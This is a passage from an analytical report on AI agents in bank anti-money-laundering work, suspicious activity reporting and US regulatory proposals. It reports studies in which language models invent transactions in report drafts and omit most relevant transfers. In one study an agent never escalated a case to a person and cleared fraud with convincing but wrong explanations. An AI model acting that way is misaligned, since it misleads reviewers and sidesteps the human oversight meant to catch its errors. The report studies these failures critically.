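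Staff may not keep the final decision, either. Taylor (2026), Nasdaq Verafin's head of commercial strategy, writes in *From Automation to Intelligence* that most institutions start by leaving the final decision to staff, but many let the agent decide lower-risk alerts as their trust in it grows. Taylor compares this to tuning a traditional monitoring system. The comparison is fair but less reassuring than Taylor intends, because tuning is what went wrong at Merrill and Community Federal.

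### Invented facts and missing ones

In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) describe their early attempts to have models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 write suspicious activity reports directly from raw case data. The drafts were coherent for simple cases. In complicated ones, the models invented interactions and transactions even when told not to add anything, and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved.

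The researchers then built a system that divides the work among several agents, including one that checks the draft against the data. Six investigators at a fintech company rated its drafts an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues convert the efficiency score to 61% and present it as the time saved, but the score only reflects the investigators' opinions about usefulness, and nobody appears to have timed the work.

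Better systems make the model cite its evidence and then check the citations. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tests this on synthetic alerts. The software retrieves numbered items, such as transactions, customer details and policy documents, and the model may cite only those. A checker rejects any citation to an item that doesn't exist and any figure that doesn't match the evidence, and the model tries again.

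The full version adds "counterfactual" checks, in which the software removes an item the model marked as important and runs the case again. If the model reaches the same conclusion and still relies on the missing item, the reason in its output did not explain its conclusion.

| Version | Citations to real evidence | Rate of inconsistent figures | Rate of invented policy | Suspicious alerts escalated |
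|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 62% | 11% | 14% | 60% |
| With evidence retrieval | 96% | 6% | 5% | 73% |
| With retrieval and counterfactual checks | 98% | 3% | 2% | 75% |

The checks nearly eliminated invented citations but did much less to reduce missed crime. Even the full version failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts. A simple rule escalated 78% of the suspicious alerts, slightly more than the best AI version. But only 18% of the alerts the rule escalated were suspicious, compared with 53% for the AI, so the AI wasted less of the investigators' time.

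Comparing an agent's statements with the record can reveal false ones, but not what the agent left out. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for omissions. The agent started from a few known transfers in each of 24 real cryptocurrency cases. It could search the surrounding records for up to 50 rounds before listing every transfer it considered part of the case. The researchers compared its lists with those from earlier investigations.

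In the median case, 95% of the transfers the agent listed were correct, and it found 66% of those it should have found. In the three largest cases, it found less than 2%. One of these was the theft from the exchange Bybit, which involved 199,518 transfers. The agent listed 2,085, of which 94% were correct. A reviewer who checked every transfer on that list would have found it very accurate but would not have seen how many were missing.

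The agent missed most of the Bybit transfers because it stopped before reaching them. In the BadgerDAO case, it retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but included only one in its answer. Some omissions were reasonable. In the Lendf.Me case, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers it retrieved but left out had a value of zero.

These cases began with a known theft, so they tested how well an agent traces money, not how well it judges whether an alert is suspicious. Fu and colleagues also ran each case only once in the main test. Still, the results are a good reason for a bank to record what an agent did not examine, such as accounts it never opened or searches it didn't finish, alongside the evidence it cites.

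### Convincing reasons for wrong decisions

In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tested whether an agent's extra research improves the decision itself. A conventional model first scored simulated mobile payments for fraud. Sharma then selected 60 difficult cases, half of them fraudulent, and gave them to an agent based on Llama 3.3, an older model. The agent could see the model's score, the main reasons for it, the accounts' connections and similar past cases.

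Calling every payment with a score of at least 0.5 fraudulent gave the right answer in 43 cases. The agent, which had the score and other information, was right in 39. It overruled the score in eight cases and was wrong in six of them. With so few cases, that split could easily be chance, so the test doesn't prove that the agent made decisions worse. But a bank has no reason to assume from this test that more research improves decisions.

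All eight times, the agent changed "fraud" to "not fraud". In one case, nine senders had paid into an account that then received a large cash-out transfer, and the model estimated a 68% chance of fraud. The agent called that score the strongest evidence and noted the nine senders. It then cleared the payment, which was fraudulent, because the nearest legitimate example in its files looked more similar than the nearest fraudulent one. The explanation was orderly and mentioned the right facts, so a busy reviewer could easily have accepted it.

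The agent could also have passed a case to a person, but it never did in 60 investigations. Sharma later found that sending a case to a person whenever the agent contradicts a confident score would have caught two of its errors without stopping any correct decision. Sharma designed this rule after seeing the same 60 cases, so it still needs testing on new ones. But the idea is sound, because the rule, rather than the agent, determines when a person reviews a case.

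Missed alerts are also a problem in computer security. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of using language models to investigate 1,247 alerts from a simulated attack on a company. All five missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to the attack. Results improved substantially when the researchers structured the search for evidence and had a separate model judge each proposed decision. Security logs differ from bank records, but the task is similar because most alerts are harmless and the agent must decide when to stop investigating.

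### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Banks usually answer concerns about these errors by saying that a person makes the final decision. That works only if the person is willing and able to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. In one experiment it cites, with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A reviewer might need only one click to close an alert that an agent has already written up, but would have to do the investigation to disagree with the agent.

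Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

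The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing something close to their real job found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. The radiologists are an important exception, so professional investigators may also be susceptible, but their training and accountability probably help.

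None of these experiments tested money laundering investigators, for whom the problem could be worse because so few alerts are really suspicious. Suppose an agent recommends closing 1,000 alerts, 20 of which are suspicious. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 without reading them is right 98% of the time and may never learn about the other 20. A careful reviewer who catches all 20 would still agree with the agent 98% of the time. A manager therefore can't tell from a high agreement rate whether the agent is very accurate or the reviewer has stopped reading.

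A bank can test this as the mammogram experiment did, by putting cases it knows to be suspicious into the queue with a recommendation to close them and counting how many the reviewers escalate. It can also have some reviewers decide before they see the agent's recommendation and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it first. Either test would take some of the time the agent saves. If reviewers catch only half of the planted cases, the bank should assume they are missing a similar share of the agent's real mistakes.

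## What happens to suspicious activity reports

When an investigator decides that an alert is justified, the bank files a SAR, and public officials decide what to do with it. Suppose the bank reports the furniture importer for its cash deposits and large transfer abroad. The report goes into FinCEN's database, where it may stay for years before anyone looks at it. The bank can't tell the importer about the report, and will probably never learn whether it helped an investigation.

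### From the bank to the investigator

US firms filed 4.8 million SARs in the year to September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is 320 times the 15,000 a year that FinCEN expected from banks in 1996, though many other kinds of firm now file too. They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions over $10,000 in the year to September 2025.

Investigators mostly reach these reports by searching for them. Officials at 464 agencies can use FinCEN's search tool, and they ran about 2.5 million searches during the year. Some federal agencies have connected the data to their own systems, where they ran another 61.4 million. These totals are a poor measure of how useful the reports are, because a search counts even if it finds nothing.

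Other officials read new reports without a suspect in mind. Teams in 94 federal judicial districts meet regularly to pick out promising SARs and assign them to an agency. These teams seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years, according to the IRS (2026).

British firms filed 866,616 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to March 2025, down from a peak of about 901,000 three years earlier (The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*). Banks filed about 85% of the 2024-25 total, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), which also gives the 866,616 figure.

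Some British reports can stop a payment. A firm that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can first ask the UK Financial Intelligence Unit for a defence against a money laundering charge. If the unit refuses, investigators gain time to freeze the money. Firms made 57,666 such requests, and the authorities kept a record £382.6 million from suspects as a result. Decisions took 2.8 days on average (CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026)). The Paypers attributes the record partly to increased enforcement capacity, so the record doesn't prove that the reports improved.

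A US bank has up to 30 days to file an ordinary SAR, which is too slow to recover money that a fraudster has just sent abroad, so FinCEN runs a separate Rapid Response Program for these cases. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million through the program. Foreign partners froze about half of that amount and returned about a quarter of it.

### What counts as use

The best US figures come from the criminal investigators at the IRS, the federal tax authority. They publish several measures for fiscal 2025, and the results depend heavily on what each measure counts.

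| Measure | Share of IRS criminal investigations | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 94% | An investigator searched the database, with or without success |
| Any report on the main suspect | 89% | A firm had filed at least one report, possibly only a routine cash report |
| A SAR on the main suspect | Nearly 80% | A firm had filed a suspicion, though it may not have helped |
| Started by any report | 11.7% | The investigation began with a SAR, a cash report or a similar filing |
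| Started by a SAR | About 10.4% | 89.3% of the 11.7% above |

Some of the SARs behind the 80% figure may have come after the investigation began. A subpoena or a news story about a customer can prompt a bank to review the account and file a report. Most of the financial firms interviewed for FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) named bad press or contact from the authorities as their main reason for reporting. Such a report can add useful detail, but the bank did not discover the crime.

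The FBI linked suspicious activity reports or cash reports to 47.6% of its active investigations of organised drug crime, 38.8% of those into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism. It also arrested 5,957 people "tied to" reports. FinCEN's review doesn't give the number of FBI investigations that began with such a report.

Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that these figures undermine the case for mass reporting. Anthony estimates from earlier years that the IRS opened 2,631 criminal investigations in 2025, and that reports started only about 275 of them. The 275 is roughly the number started by SARs alone, and including cash reports and other filings would raise it to 308. But the 28.7 million includes cash reports, which make up three-quarters of the total and require no suspicion.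 A fairer comparison is one IRS investigation for every 17,500 SARs, and the IRS is only one of the agencies that use them.

Anthony's stronger point is that if reports help mainly after investigators have a suspect, the government could get a warrant for the bank's records instead. Anthony recalls a former FinCEN director saying that the FBI valued the data as a source of verified names and addresses. The IRS figures suggest that SARs help existing investigations far more often than they start new ones. But an investigator needs to know which bank to name in the warrant, and a SAR can identify it.

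Singapore publishes a similar measure for its financial intelligence unit. FATF found that 26% of the unit's intelligence packages started investigations. This can't be compared with the IRS's 11.7% because the IRS figure is a share of investigations, while Singapore's is a share of packages that analysts had already selected and combined.

### Crying wolf

Banks have a strong incentive to file weak reports. In the United States, regulators can fine a bank for missing a crime but not for reporting an innocent customer in good faith. Takáts (2006) built an economic model of this problem in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*.

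In the model, a bank checks a transaction, forms an imperfect suspicion and decides whether to report it. The government then chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank only if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report. If *p* is the probability that the transaction is criminal, *c* the cost of filing and *E* the expected penalty for staying silent about a real crime, the bank files when *p* × *E* is greater than *c*, or:

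*p* > *c* ÷ *E*

Suppose a bank that fails to report a real crime has a 1% chance of a $2 million penalty, so the expected penalty, *E*, is $20,000. If a report costs $200, the bank files whenever it thinks the probability of crime is above 1%. If AI cuts the cost to $20, for example by drafting the report, the bank files above 0.1%, even though the law and the bank's view of the customer haven't changed.

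The table below shows what this could do to a bank's reports, again with invented numbers.

| Suspicion | Transactions | Probability of crime | Expected crimes | Reported at $200? | Reported at $20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 20% | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Weak | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | No | Yes |

At $200 a report, the bank files 1,100 reports covering 40 crimes. At $20, it files 11,100 reports covering 90 crimes. An official who can read only 1,000 reports, and can't tell the strong ones from the weak, would find about 36 crimes in the first case and eight in the second, even though the second set of reports covers more crimes.

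Takáts assumes that a report can't convey how suspicious the bank was. If each report carried a reliable score and the official read the highest-scoring ones first, reading 1,000 reports would uncover about 38 crimes in either case. The extra reports also do less harm to an investigator searching for a name, and may even help, because the database covers more criminals. So over-reporting mainly hurts officials looking for new suspects, the work that depends most on banks noticing something first.

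If fines are too low, the bank saves money by not checking at all. Takáts finds that moderate fines work best and that very high ones make the bank report everything. Investigators then prosecute no more laundering than if the bank had reported nothing, so the bank's effort is wasted. The highest fine that avoids this result is proportional to the cost of filing a report, so if filing costs a tenth as much, the fine must also fall to a tenth.

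Takáts therefore recommends lower fines and, where necessary, a fee for each report. In the example above, a fee of $180 would bring the bank's cost back to $200 and its threshold back to 1%. The fee would make the bank pay for the attention its reports divert from other banks' reports. But it would be hard to defend politically, because the state would be charging banks for information it requires them to provide.

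US fines have risen instead. Takáts worried about penalties such as the $50 million fine against AmSouth Bank in 2004. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion, mostly on TD Bank. Early US evidence fitted the theory, as fines and reports rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell. But prosecutions also depend on budgets and priorities, so this is weak evidence that excessive reporting caused the fall.

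### Whether better models improve the reports

AI can make a bank's suspicions more accurate as well as making reports cheaper, and in Takáts's model, greater accuracy can offset the effect of cheaper filing. A fine can make the bank both check transactions and report selectively only if checking a transaction doesn't cost too much compared with filing a report. When laundering is rare and the bank's judgment is right 90% of the time, checking can cost up to about eight times as much as filing. At 99% accuracy, the limit rises to about 98 times. A tenfold cut in filing costs would therefore do little damage in the model if accuracy rose from 90% to 99%. AI that only drafted reports would cut filing costs without improving accuracy.

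Pressure on banks doesn't always produce worse reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared reporting by Italian banks before and after inspections with reporting by banks that were not inspected. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. This is good evidence that extra reports aren't necessarily worthless, but the study examined inspections, not AI or heavier fines.

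The clearest example of software raising the number of reports is in Singapore. In 2022 its financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), began pressing the largest local banks and digital banks to improve their controls. After they adopted data analytics, the number of suspicious transaction reports, Singapore's equivalent of SARs, rose from 270 in the second quarter of 2022 to 2,694 in the same quarter of 2024, and the number of customers the banks removed rose from 318 to 2,676. FATF presents this as a success, but the figures don't include how many of the extra reports helped an investigation. Reports could have increased tenfold because the software found much more crime or because it led the banks to report much weaker suspicions. Elsewhere in its evaluation, FATF suggests that defensive reporting may explain the large number of reports from some of Singapore's lower-risk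 sectors, such as life insurers and money changers.

US totals don't yet show a surge in suspicious activity reports. Filings rose by about 7% in fiscal 2023 and by about 2% in each of the next two years, while banks were adopting AI. They may still surge as AI drafting spreads and makes reports cheaper to produce.

### No measure of success

Firms seldom learn what happened to their suspicious activity reports, so it is hard to tell whether AI improves them. The main reason, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, was that law enforcement agencies mostly didn't record how they used the reports or whether the reports affected a case. FinCEN therefore had little to pass on to firms. Congress had ordered the Justice Department to produce annual statistics, including how often reports contributed to arrests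 and convictions. None of the agencies the department asked supplied these statistics for its first report, though the second contained more data.

FinCEN surveys the people who search its database. In 2025, 91% of about 1,400 respondents found the data valuable for detecting or deterring crime. But FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) reports response rates of between 2% and 10% for 2018 to 2022. People who find the data useful may also be more likely to answer.

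Without feedback from the police, the bank's model can learn only from the bank's own decisions, and the bank counts every report it files as a success. The bank doesn't find out that the police have never found a certain kind of report useful, or that a report it nearly didn't file helped solve a case.

Supervisors have the same problem, because examiners can check whether a bank filed on time and followed its procedures but can't rank banks by how much crime their reports helped to solve. A bank that files many weak reports may therefore look more diligent than one that files fewer but better reports. This adds to the pressure to file that Takáts described.

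Better records of outcomes would only partly solve this. At the rate of one IRS investigation per 17,500 SARs, the reports of a bank that files 10,000 a year would lead to an investigation about every 21 months on average, which is too few for any model to learn much from. A bank would get more useful information if investigators briefly rated each report they opened and officials rated a random sample of the rest.

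Firms do get some feedback. The IRS began a program called CI-FIRST in March 2025 to give firms practical advice on their reports. The UK unit publishes case studies, and its June 2026 booklet describes how SARs helped investigators trace about £1 million in suspected criminal proceeds, according to Plenitude's *UKFIU Publishes June 2026 SARs Reporter Booklet* (2026). Staff can learn what to look for from such examples, but a bank can't use them to judge how good its other reports were.

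GAO also recommended in 2024 that the Justice Department develop a way to track the outcomes of money laundering investigations across the government. The department gave the work to its organised crime and drug task forces, which were building a shared database. In 2025 it closed the task force program and divided some of the program's functions among other agencies. The recommendation was still open in GAO's latest update.

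### Fewer reports of little value

On October 9, 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators issued guidance meant to free banks from work that produces little useful information (FinCEN, 2025). It did not change banks' legal duties, but it corrected three habits they had developed.

Banks don't have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) just because a customer's cash deposits are close to $10,000. They need a reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a cash report, so a bank may not need to file a SAR on a restaurant that regularly deposits $9,000 in takings. Banks also don't have to carry out a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued, and can now rely on their ordinary monitoring. FinCEN suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and over time this came to be treated as a requirement.

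The guidance also confirms that banks do not have to document a decision not to file, and that a short statement is usually enough if they choose to. Mondaq's *FinCEN and banking regulators issue new FAQs on suspicious activity reports* reports that Treasury Under Secretary Hurley had acknowledged the industry's complaint that this paperwork was becoming "increasingly onerous".

The paperwork matters in Takáts's model because it raises the cost of not filing. Suppose a bank spends $200 to file a report but $150 to explain why it didn't. Filing then costs only $50 more than not filing, and with an expected penalty of $20,000, the bank files at any probability above 0.25%. Without the paperwork, the threshold returns to 1%. The guidance therefore gives banks a reason to file fewer weak reports, even if fines stay the same.

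A bank that uses AI has good reason to keep a short, standard record of why it decided not to file a report. Models learn from these decisions as examples of innocent activity, and testers need the reasons to find out whether the software or the staff made a mistake. Keeping short records would preserve most of the saving from the guidance. The guidance came out nine days after fiscal 2025 ended, so FinCEN's figures for that year are too early to show whether it worked.

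### Requests from the state and sharing between banks

Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets investigators ask thousands of institutions at once whether they have dealt with a suspect. Investigators must have credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering, and FinCEN passes their requests on to the institutions. In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies. Institutions found 64,259 matches, or about nine per subject.

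An investigator learns from a match which bank to ask for records. This slightly strengthens Anthony's case for warrants, because it gives investigators another way to find a known suspect's accounts. But matches can't replace reports about people nobody suspects yet.

Section 314(b) lets registered institutions share information with each other about possible money laundering or terrorism, so banks that have each seen only part of a money trail can compare records.

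This sharing is growing from a small base. Firms mentioned it in 65,480 SARs in fiscal 2025, about 1.4% of all SARs and up 36% from the 48,223 in FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. The number of registered institutions rose from about 6,100 to 7,200, but the number that mentioned sharing in a report stayed at about 1,690, so the increase came from more reports per firm. These figures don't measure how often sharing helped to catch anyone. Sharing is voluntary, and a bank has to suspect something before it knows whom to ask.

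Singapore's police, supervisors and banks exchange information about specific cases through a partnership called ACIP. In 2019, one of the banks told the police about a company that seemed to be financing shipments that didn't exist. The police shared the information with other banks, which searched their own records and filed reports. In 2023 a court convicted the company's former chief financial officer, who received a 20-year sentence for deceiving 16 financial institutions out of more than $469 million. No single lender could have seen the full scale of the fraud. FATF chose the case as an example of success, so it doesn't show how often such exchanges work.

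### Singapore's COSMIC platform

COSMIC, a secure platform that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) launched on April 1, 2024, lets six large banks share information about suspicious customers (MAS, 2024). MAS developed it with the six banks, which are DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered. Sharing is voluntary, and a bank may share a customer's details only if the customer shows several warning signs and meets set thresholds. The platform covers three risks in commercial banking: misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

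According to FATF, COSMIC led in its first year to 461 additional reports, covering more than S$1.6 billion (about US$1.18 billion), and to the closure of 1,152 suspicious accounts. It also led directly to the detection of two suspicious networks, and further checks by MAS and the banks found several more.

The networks are the most promising result because they are the hardest for a single bank to see. The other figures are harder to interpret. FATF doesn't report how many of the 461 reports led to an investigation or how many of the closed accounts belonged to innocent customers. The S$1.6 billion is the value of the reported activity, not the amount recovered or proven to be criminal.

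Sharing can also spread a mistake. If one bank wrongly suspects the furniture importer and five others see the warning, each may become more cautious, and the importer could lose several accounts. The banks may then take each other's caution as confirmation, although all of it came from the same evidence. To prevent this, each bank would need to see the original evidence and keep its own findings separate from what it received from other banks.

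Singapore plans to expand COSMIC to other major banks and to let banks share information about significant cases beyond the three original risks (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*, 2026). MAS aims to finish within two years, and says it will weigh wider sharing against customers' privacy and the risk that banks will drop too many customers (Fintech News Singapore).

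## What US regulators still control

US regulators write the standard that a compliance program must meet and examine programs against it. They also demand evidence that the models work, order firms to fix problems and review past transactions, and penalise failures. In 2026 they proposed to keep all of these powers but use the strongest ones less often against banks. They don't choose a bank's monitoring software, set its thresholds or decide which alerts its staff read.

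### Who holds each power

The Treasury Secretary has delegated administration of the Bank Secrecy Act to FinCEN, which writes the program rules for 11 kinds of firm, including banks, brokers, casinos and jewel dealers. FinCEN has delegated examinations to the agencies that already supervise those firms, but it notes in the Federal Register that it has not given the bank supervisors power to enforce its rules.

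Bank supervisors can still act, because separate banking laws let them write and enforce their own program rules. The OCC supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined it, the FDIC supervises most other state banks, and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions. A bank must therefore follow two similar sets of program rules, and two agencies can penalise it for the same failure.

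The SEC examines brokers under authority delegated by FinCEN and enforces the reporting duty through its own securities rules. It used those rules to fine Merrill Lynch separately from Merrill's parent. FINRA, an industry body, can also examine and discipline its member brokers.

| Power | Over a bank | Over a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program standard | FinCEN and the bank's supervisor | FinCEN, with further rules from FINRA |
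| Examine the program | The supervisor | The SEC and FINRA |
| Demand evidence about models | The supervisor, during an examination | The SEC and FINRA, during an examination |
| Order repairs and look-backs | The supervisor or FinCEN, often in a consent order | The SEC, FINRA or FinCEN, often in a settlement |
| Penalise | FinCEN and the supervisor | FinCEN, the SEC and FINRA |

The Justice Department can also prosecute wilful violations by either kind of firm. None of these agencies has a separate power over AI, so an examiner who wants to know how a bank's model works relies on the general power to examine the bank's compliance program.

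### Designing a program and running it

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would rewrite the program rules for all 11 kinds of firm. A firm would have to establish a program, meaning design it properly, and maintain it, meaning carry out that design "in all material respects".

To establish a program, a firm would need largely the same parts the law already requires, with controls "reasonably designed" to comply with the law and address the firm's risks. An explicit duty to assess risk would be new for banks, though many already do it. Firms would also have to consider FinCEN's national priorities, a list of the criminal threats that most concern the government. The list discussed in the proposal dates from June 2021, although the statute requires an update at least every four years. FinCEN concedes that the list doesn't specifically address some newer threats, such as "pig butchering" investment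 scams. Firms don't have to build the priorities into their programs until a final rule takes effect, according to FinCEN (2026).

A firm would have to update its risk assessment promptly when it knows, or has reason to know, that its risks have changed significantly. FinCEN's examples of what could change those risks include new products, mergers and new technology for reducing risk, so a bank that replaces its fixed monitoring rules with a machine-learning model may need to update its assessment. If a firm's program becomes too outdated for its risks, FinCEN could treat the firm as no longer having an established program.

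FinCEN believes that firms know their customers and risks better than the government does, and it doesn't want examiners to second-guess reasonable decisions. Suppose a bank rates furniture importers as low-risk and assigns few investigators to them. An examiner could not object just because she would have given them a higher risk rating. But if the bank kept the low rating after its own tests showed that importers' accounts produced unusually many suspicious activity reports, the examiner could conclude that the bank's program was not reasonably designed.

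### When regulators could act against a bank

The proposal would treat faults in the design of a bank's program differently from faults in its operation. It would not limit what regulators can do about a bank that has failed to establish a program. Once a bank has established one, FinCEN could take enforcement action over the program only for a "significant or systemic" failure to implement it. The same limit would apply to "significant supervisory action" by FinCEN, or by a supervisor using power that FinCEN has delegated.

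A significant supervisory action is a written communication in which a regulator identifies a weakness, tells the bank to correct it and anticipates significant or program-wide repairs. Informal comments by examiners don't count, but FinCEN lists them among the ways a bank can learn that its program isn't working. It warns that a bank that fails to respond reasonably risks formal action.

The protection would apply only to banks, though FinCEN asked whether it should also cover brokers, casinos and other kinds of firm. It would not affect criminal liability. The draft text ties the protection to the program requirements, so FinCEN could apparently still penalise a bank with a sound program for failing to file a particular report.

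It can be hard to tell a design fault from an operating fault in software. If a bank's policy is to monitor all foreign transfers and a broken data feed drops a third of them, the bank has failed to carry out its policy, which is an operating fault. If the policy excludes transfers under $50,000 and launderers send $49,000 at a time, the design is at fault. Merrill's threshold of 20 looks like a design fault, because the software worked as its owners had configured it.

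FinCEN's examples do not clearly separate design failures from operating failures. It treats risk assessment as part of a program's design, but its examples of operating failures include gaps in risk assessment that cause monitoring systems to miss large volumes or whole types of transactions. A bank accused of such a gap would prefer to call it an operating failure, because its supervisor would then have to show that the failure was significant or systemic. FinCEN asked commenters whether it should clarify these terms. It should, because whether a regulator may act at all could depend on which term applies.

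Automation may make systemic failure easier to prove, because triage software with a faulty rule repeats the same mistake for every customer the rule applies to, whereas an investigator who wrongly closes one alert makes an isolated mistake. The bank could still argue that the rule affected too few customers to be significant.

### Asking FinCEN first

Before taking significant supervisory action under delegated power, a bank supervisor would have to give FinCEN's director 30 days' written notice, or less if it needed to deal urgently with an unsafe practice. It would send FinCEN the relevant parts of its draft report, the examiners' working papers and the bank's submissions. The supervisor would have to consider the director's views but could act even if the director disagreed.

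The OCC, FDIC and NCUA issued a joint proposal alongside FinCEN's. According to the OCC's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program Requirements* (2026), the joint proposal would apply the same consultation to the agencies' own enforcement actions and confirm that banks may share any information with FinCEN about certain supervisory and enforcement actions. This could let a bank give FinCEN its side of the case while FinCEN reviews the supervisor's plan.

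The Federal Reserve did not join that proposal. It issued its own on July 7, 2026, covering 858 institutions, according to Orrick's *Fed proposes risk-based BSA/AML program requirements for supervised banks* (2026). Like the other agencies, it would reserve its strongest actions for significant or systemic failures. But it left out the provision that would make FinCEN the "gatekeeper" of enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026). FinCEN's own rule would still require the Federal Reserve to consult FinCEN when using delegated power. If all the proposals became final as drafted, a national bank and a similar state bank could go through different procedures for the same failure.

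FinCEN's main argument is that consultation would make supervision more consistent and let FinCEN tell supervisors how useful a bank's program has been. An examiner who sees late paperwork may not know that the bank's reports helped break up a fraud ring. FinCEN may not know either, since law enforcement agencies have mostly failed to record how they use reports. It would therefore be able to tell supervisors more about a few banks with well-known successes than about the rest.

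Consultation also takes time, and FinCEN acknowledges that it adds layers of review. FinCEN asked whether to require consultation only for banks with at least $10 billion in assets, or to let banks request it. If banks could request it, those that did would probably be the ones that expected FinCEN to be more lenient than their supervisor.

None of these program proposals is final, so banks still have to meet the existing standard. Morrison Foerster still described them as proposed rules in its review of October 26, 2026, and FinCEN issued another proposal, on customer due diligence, in November. FinCEN's program rule would take effect 12 months after the agency issued the final version.

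### Credit for using AI

FinCEN's director would have to consider whether a bank had advanced the national priorities when deciding whether to act against it, or when reviewing a supervisor's plan to do so. A bank could show this by giving investigators highly useful information, or through innovative work with "demonstrable outputs", including effective use of AI. The director would also consider the bank's size and whether it had little to contribute because its business was low-risk.

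A bank would have to show results to earn this credit, not just buy an AI system. Faster closures or more reports would be weak evidence. Comparing the old and new systems on the same transactions would provide better evidence, with investigators checking samples of what each system flagged and did not flag. FinCEN has not specified what evidence it would accept, and asked commenters how the director should judge innovative work.

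FinCEN also promises that a firm experimenting responsibly with new technology will face no extra risk of formal action "solely" because it used that technology. This might reassure a bank that wants to run an AI system alongside its old one, but it would not excuse the bank if the AI system replaced the old one and missed crimes that the old one had caught.

The Treasury has encouraged AI in other documents too. FinCEN cites the department's 2024 strategy on illicit finance, which discussed how machine learning and language models could help firms analyse data. It also cites a March 2026 report to Congress on tools for detecting crime involving digital assets. But FinCEN doesn't require any particular technology, and recognises that new tools may not suit smaller firms. The proposal would also delete two old references to automation: a requirement that casinos with automated data systems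 use them for compliance, and an instruction that money services businesses integrate their compliance procedures with such systems.

### Less paperwork or less scrutiny

Supporters of the change think banks waste effort satisfying examiners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has criticised supervisors' "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". FinCEN (2026) argues that flexibility will shift programs from a "check-the-box" exercise toward the most serious threats. If investigators no longer have to write long justifications for closing harmless alerts, they have more time for the difficult ones.

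FinCEN made many of the changes in response to complaints about its 2024 draft. The draft received 86 comments from members of Congress, industry groups, corporate transparency campaigners and others. FinCEN's summary of these comments shows how much its position has changed.

| In the 2024 draft | What commenters said | In the 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Firms take both higher and lower risks into account when allocating resources | Examiners might still penalise firms for spending less on low-risk customers | Firms direct more resources to higher-risk customers "rather than toward lower-risk customers" |
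| One risk assessment process, which must consider the firm's past reports | Firms use several processes, and risk assessments should guide reports, not the reverse | Firms may use several processes and need not consider past reports |
| The board approves and oversees the program | This would burden volunteer boards and tribal councils | Senior managers may approve it instead |
| People in the United States must perform the duty to run the program | Moving overseas compliance staff would be costly | Only the responsible officer must be in the country |
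| Six months to comply | Firms need at least a year | 12 months |

Several commenters also asked FinCEN to make clear that an effective program does not have to be perfect. FinCEN now says that no firm can detect and report every illicit transaction, and that a program can be effective without preventing every minor abuse. This is sensible because a standard of perfection would put every bank in violation and encourage the defensive reporting that Takáts described.

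One objection is that banks would evaluate their own compliance. A bank would assess its own risks, choose where to spend its money and arrange its own testing. Examiners would judge its spending largely by whether it matched the bank's risk assessment. FinCEN also wants auditors not to substitute their judgment for the firm's, so examiners and auditors would both become more deferential.

FinCEN replies that it will not accept "paper programs" that meet the rule on their face but don't detect or prevent crime. This is convincing when a bank's own evidence shows a problem, as Merrill's did, but less so when the bank has little evidence. Community Federal's internal auditor had not effectively tested the high-risk parts of its program, so there was less evidence to contradict the bank's view of itself. Weak testing can itself be a violation, but an examiner may have to look closely at the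 customers and transactions to recognise that the testing is weak.

Lawyers at King & Spalding (2026) see a significant shift in regulatory philosophy, from checklists to outcomes. America's Credit Unions, a trade association, says that the core requirements are generally consistent with what many credit unions already have to do, and that the most distinct change is how supervisors would enforce them. These views are compatible, because a bank's duties could stay much the same while the consequences of breaching them changed greatly.

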